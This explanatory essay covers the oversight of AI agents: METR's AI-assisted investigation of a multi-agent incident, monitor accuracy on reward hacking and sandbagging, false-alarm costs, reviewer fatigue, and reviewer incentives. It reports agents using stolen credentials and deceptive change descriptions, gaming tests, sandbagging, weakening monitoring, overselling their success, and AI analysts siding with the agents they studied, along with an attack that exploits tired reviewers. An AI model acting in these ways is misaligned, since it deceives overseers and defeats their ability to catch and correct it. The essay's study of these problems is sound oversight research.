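METR's team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed other agents. The agents searched for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read. OpenAI provided the processing, worth $400,000, for free. Paying people $50 an hour to read everything once would have cost nearly $10 million.

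The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages take about 33 hours to read, so by Simon's standard they were an excellent filter. But their reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand and had to rely on the analysts for the rest.

The investigators discovered some mistakes late. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts that agents had altered found 96, but it missed alterations by the agent that had set up the main message board. The investigators expect there are other errors they never caught.

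The analysts' habit of adopting the viewpoint of the agent under study caused subtler problems. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and gave it an innocent-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The team then asked a second analyst to review the behavior. It shared the first one's bias and made the mistake worse, replying that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

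METR also had no safeguard against dishonest analysts, and it worried that reading about agents working together might make Sol more likely to side with them.

METR replies that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. It also thinks that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but the work would have taken 98 years. Semafor treated the incident as a test of whether people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and concluded that the idea "came up short". That seems too harsh a verdict on the investigation, since three people produced a detailed account of some 1,200 agents in six days and explained where it was weak. However, they could not say how often their analysts had been wrong.

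### How accurate AI filters are

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tried to measure this by giving AI models transcripts that people had already labeled. Most came from MALT, a dataset that METR (2025) built from 10,919 runs on software and research tasks. It includes 103 runs with reward hacking, in which an agent gamed the measure of success instead of doing the task. People had also checked 1,014 other runs and found them harmless.

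The dataset also covers sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms, though these examples are mostly artificial. METR told a model to sabotage its task, then had a second model remove any mention of that instruction from the first model's reasoning.

In METR's tests, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the misbehavior at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Sol's security safeguards had similarly hindered METR's investigators at OpenAI until the company switched them off. A principal should therefore check that a model will do the task before building a filter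 around it.

The detection rates are probably higher than monitors would achieve in ordinary use. METR found its examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the dataset includes only the reward hacking that those methods caught. METR also warns that its artificial sandbagging is often obvious, and that doing well on the dataset is not enough to show that a monitor can detect real risks.

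### What a 5 percent false-alarm rate costs

Reward hacking is common in this dataset, at about 9 percent of runs if we count only the 103 confirmed cases and the 1,014 runs that people found harmless. METR says such frequencies are not a meaningful base rate, and studies of other agents suggest serious misconduct is usually rarer.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, used an AI judge to examine about 8,600 real coding sessions. About half came from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce's staff. The judge looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission, and counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. It found severe cases in 1.9 percent of the public sessions and in none of the 3,671 Transluce sessions. For agents that oversold their success, the figures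 were 1.8 and 0.1 percent.

An AI judge produced these rates, so they could include false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless sessions, about half of the 1.9 percent would be mistakes. But it flagged none of the 3,671 Transluce sessions, so its false-alarm rate is probably well below 1 percent, at least for sessions like those.

Another low figure comes from *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a new agent model. The report confirmed reward hacking in four of 4,352 runs, all four of them attempts at the same faulty task.

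The table shows what Hall and Thompson's results would mean at different base rates. In it, "nearly all" means 98 percent, the detection rate in the worked example.

| Base rate | Real problems flagged per 100,000 transcripts | False alarms per 100,000 transcripts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% (METR's dataset) | about 9,040 | about 4,540 | 67% |
| 1.9% (public coding sessions) | about 1,860 | about 4,900 | 28% |
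| 0.1% (Transluce's own sessions) | about 98 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% (the worked example) | about 1 | about 5,000 | 0.02% |

The number of false alarms barely changes as real problems become rarer. With a million records a day, as in the worked example, this filter would raise about 50,000 false alarms, and checking its flags would take more than 1,000 reviewers. The filter could still be useful to a company that wants to know which agents oversell their work, since more than a quarter of the flags in the second row are real. It would not be enough on its own to find problems as rare as those in the last row.

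Hall and Thompson reach a similar conclusion. They think the models they tested are not a feasible solution where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. If d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the estimate is:

**base rate = (share of records flagged − f) / (d − f)**

If the filter flags 6.8 percent of records, the base rate is about 1.9 percent. This estimate is less reliable for rare problems. When the true rate is 0.1 percent, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. A sample of 1,014 harmless runs can measure a 5 percent false-alarm rate only to within about 1.3 points. The method therefore works well for common faults but can't show that rare ones are absent.

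### Narrow filters and honest failures

Some filters do better because they look for something more specific. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector that looks for answers the agent did not reach through its own work, such as a correct value that appears in nothing the agent ran or read. People checked all 63 of its flags for two models and found every one correct. The researchers also planted correct answers in runs that the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of the 38 cases where nothing supported the answer, and 2 of the 45 where the agent's code had produced it.

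This is impressive, but the detector's task was easier because cheating was common. It flagged cheating in about one in eight of one model's runs and half of the other's. The 45 controls are also too few to show whether it would work where problems are rare, since they are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1 to 15 percent.

A filter can also mistake an agent that tried and failed for one that cheated. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and finds that more capable monitors are better at telling cheating from failure. The paper's standard for a good result allowed false alarms on up to 20 percent of honest failures. If half the records in the worked example were honest failures, a filter with that false-alarm rate would flag 100,000 harmless records a day. A principal that tests a filter only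 on successful runs could badly underestimate the reviewers' workload.

### Reviewers who get tired

The staffing estimates so far assume that a reviewer is as careful with the last flag of the day as with the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explores what happens if reviewers tire, using a simulation rather than a study of people.

In the simulation, an AI guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the rest, which means it sends them to a person. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a certain capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with every review until it reaches 20 percent:

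**reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2**

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches 60 percent of dangerous actions by the 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th onward. Safety is highest when the guard escalates a moderate number of actions, because escalating too few lets dangerous actions go ahead without review, while escalating too many tires the reviewer with harmless actions before the dangerous ones arrive.

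| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No organization should adopt 64 or 72 percent as a target. Turan chose difficult cases and labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. Where serious problems are rare, the safest share would probably be much lower. Turan also acknowledges that the peak follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, which nobody has tested on people who review agents.

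Even the meaning of "dangerous" is uncertain here. Turan wrote the labels alone, then had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe.

Still, the model explains how flagging harmless actions can do damage. The flags use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous actions come up in the queue. This is hard to avoid when agents are waiting for approval, because the reviewer has to take requests more or less as they arrive. Someone who reviews finished transcripts can start with the most suspicious and stop when tired, so extra flags at the bottom of the list do little harm. Anthropic does something similar when it sends people only the highest-priority cases each week.

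An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In one simulation, the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and a malicious action hidden among 50 routine ones was approved 40 percent of the time. When the guard escalated only 26 percent of routine actions, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

### Paying people to look carefully

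Reviewers may also be careless because careful work rarely benefits them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, argue that motivating careful review is expensive when failures are rare. A reviewer who approves everything will almost always be right, like the Foreign Office official who predicted peace every year. An employer may struggle to tell that reviewer from a diligent one.

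A simple illustration, with figures that are not theirs, shows how quickly the cost can rise. Suppose that examining a flag properly costs a reviewer $10 worth of effort more than glancing at it, and that only a proper examination reveals a real problem. The employer pays a bonus for each problem found. If p is the share of flags that are real, careful work is worthwhile for the reviewer only when:

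**bonus > $10 / p**

If both filters from the worked example are used and their errors are independent, 8.8 percent of flags are real, so the bonus has to be about $114. With one filter, only about 0.1 percent are real, and the bonus has to be about $10,000. A better filter therefore reduces both the amount of careful review and the bonus needed to motivate it. Better-behaved agents raise the necessary bonus, which roughly doubles when the number of serious problems halves.

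An employer could punish missed problems instead, but it would learn about very few of them. Seeded tests help because they give reviewers something to find, and they expose anyone who approves everything.

### How developers oversee agents

Interviews with people who use agents at work suggest that they ration their attention much as one would expect from these arguments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents daily. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Instead, they set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent, and reviewed the result.

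The developers often relied on shortcuts in their reviews. Some assumed an agent had followed its plan, so they judged its work by whether the plan looked sensible. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both shortcuts fail in the cases a principal worries about most, because an agent can depart from a plan the reviewer liked, and reward hacking often consists of passing a test without doing the work.

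The developers also found agents' code harder to review than their own. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When they asked an agent to fix a mistake, they often had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

The developers still reviewed some work closely. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. This is a sensible use of limited attention, similar to reviewing only the riskiest acts. The developers also gave agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards, which is probably part of why they lacked interest in live monitoring. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were describing agents from 2025. The interviews show how some experienced users allocate their effort, but not how many mistakes got through.

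Reviewers inside AI companies may face a similar temptation. Agents submit code with their own explanation of what they did and why, and researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that reviewers tend to accept the stated intention. Their analysis, described in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), is based on what the leading companies had published. Hiding the explanation until the reviewer has formed a first opinion might help, but it would slow the review.

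*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem will get worse with time, because people who leave a task to agents gradually lose the skills they need to judge it, and repeated requests for approval teach them to stop paying attention. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. Much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it suggests that reviewers of agents may decline but doesn't measure how fast. Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

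### Checking the filters

Filters remove most of the reading, but somebody still has to find out what they miss. In the worked example, about one in every five million records that the single filter clears contains a serious problem. At ten minutes a record, a person reading cleared records at random would need about 400 years to find one. In the bonus example, the employer would have to offer about $50 million for finding one.

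So people have to check filters against cases whose answers they already know, and producing those cases takes careful work. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 transcripts by hand for its MALT dataset. Another 8,229 are only presumed harmless, and METR expects about 6 percent of those labels, or about 490, to be wrong. By comparison, the dataset has 103 confirmed cases of reward hacking. A principal that tested a filter on the unreviewed transcripts could easily count correct flags as false alarms.

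The known cases also go out of date. According to Help Net Security, when a company introduces a new model, its monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behavior until somebody updates them. Checking the rest of a monitoring system takes specialists too. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each assigned a researcher to a three-week review of OpenAI's system, and that the review produced a 61-page report.

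All this is still far less work than reading the records, and it doesn't grow with the number of records. A test with 400 seeded cases measures a detection rate about as precisely for a hundred million records as for one million. The work grows when the principal adopts new models, changes its filters or gives its agents new kinds of tasks. This is the best reason to think that filters shrink the shortage rather than move it. But the people who remain need to be able to invent realistic misconduct and recognize kinds they have not seen before, and fewer people can do that than can work through a queue of flags.

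A principal could have another AI model do some of the checking, but then somebody has to check that model. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether models can faithfully audit other models from the same company.

Another risk, according to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, is that companies will gradually drop monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Such a rule may be useless, or the event it covers may not have happened yet. The principal can test the rule by planting an example of the event, but must still judge whether the danger is worth guarding against.
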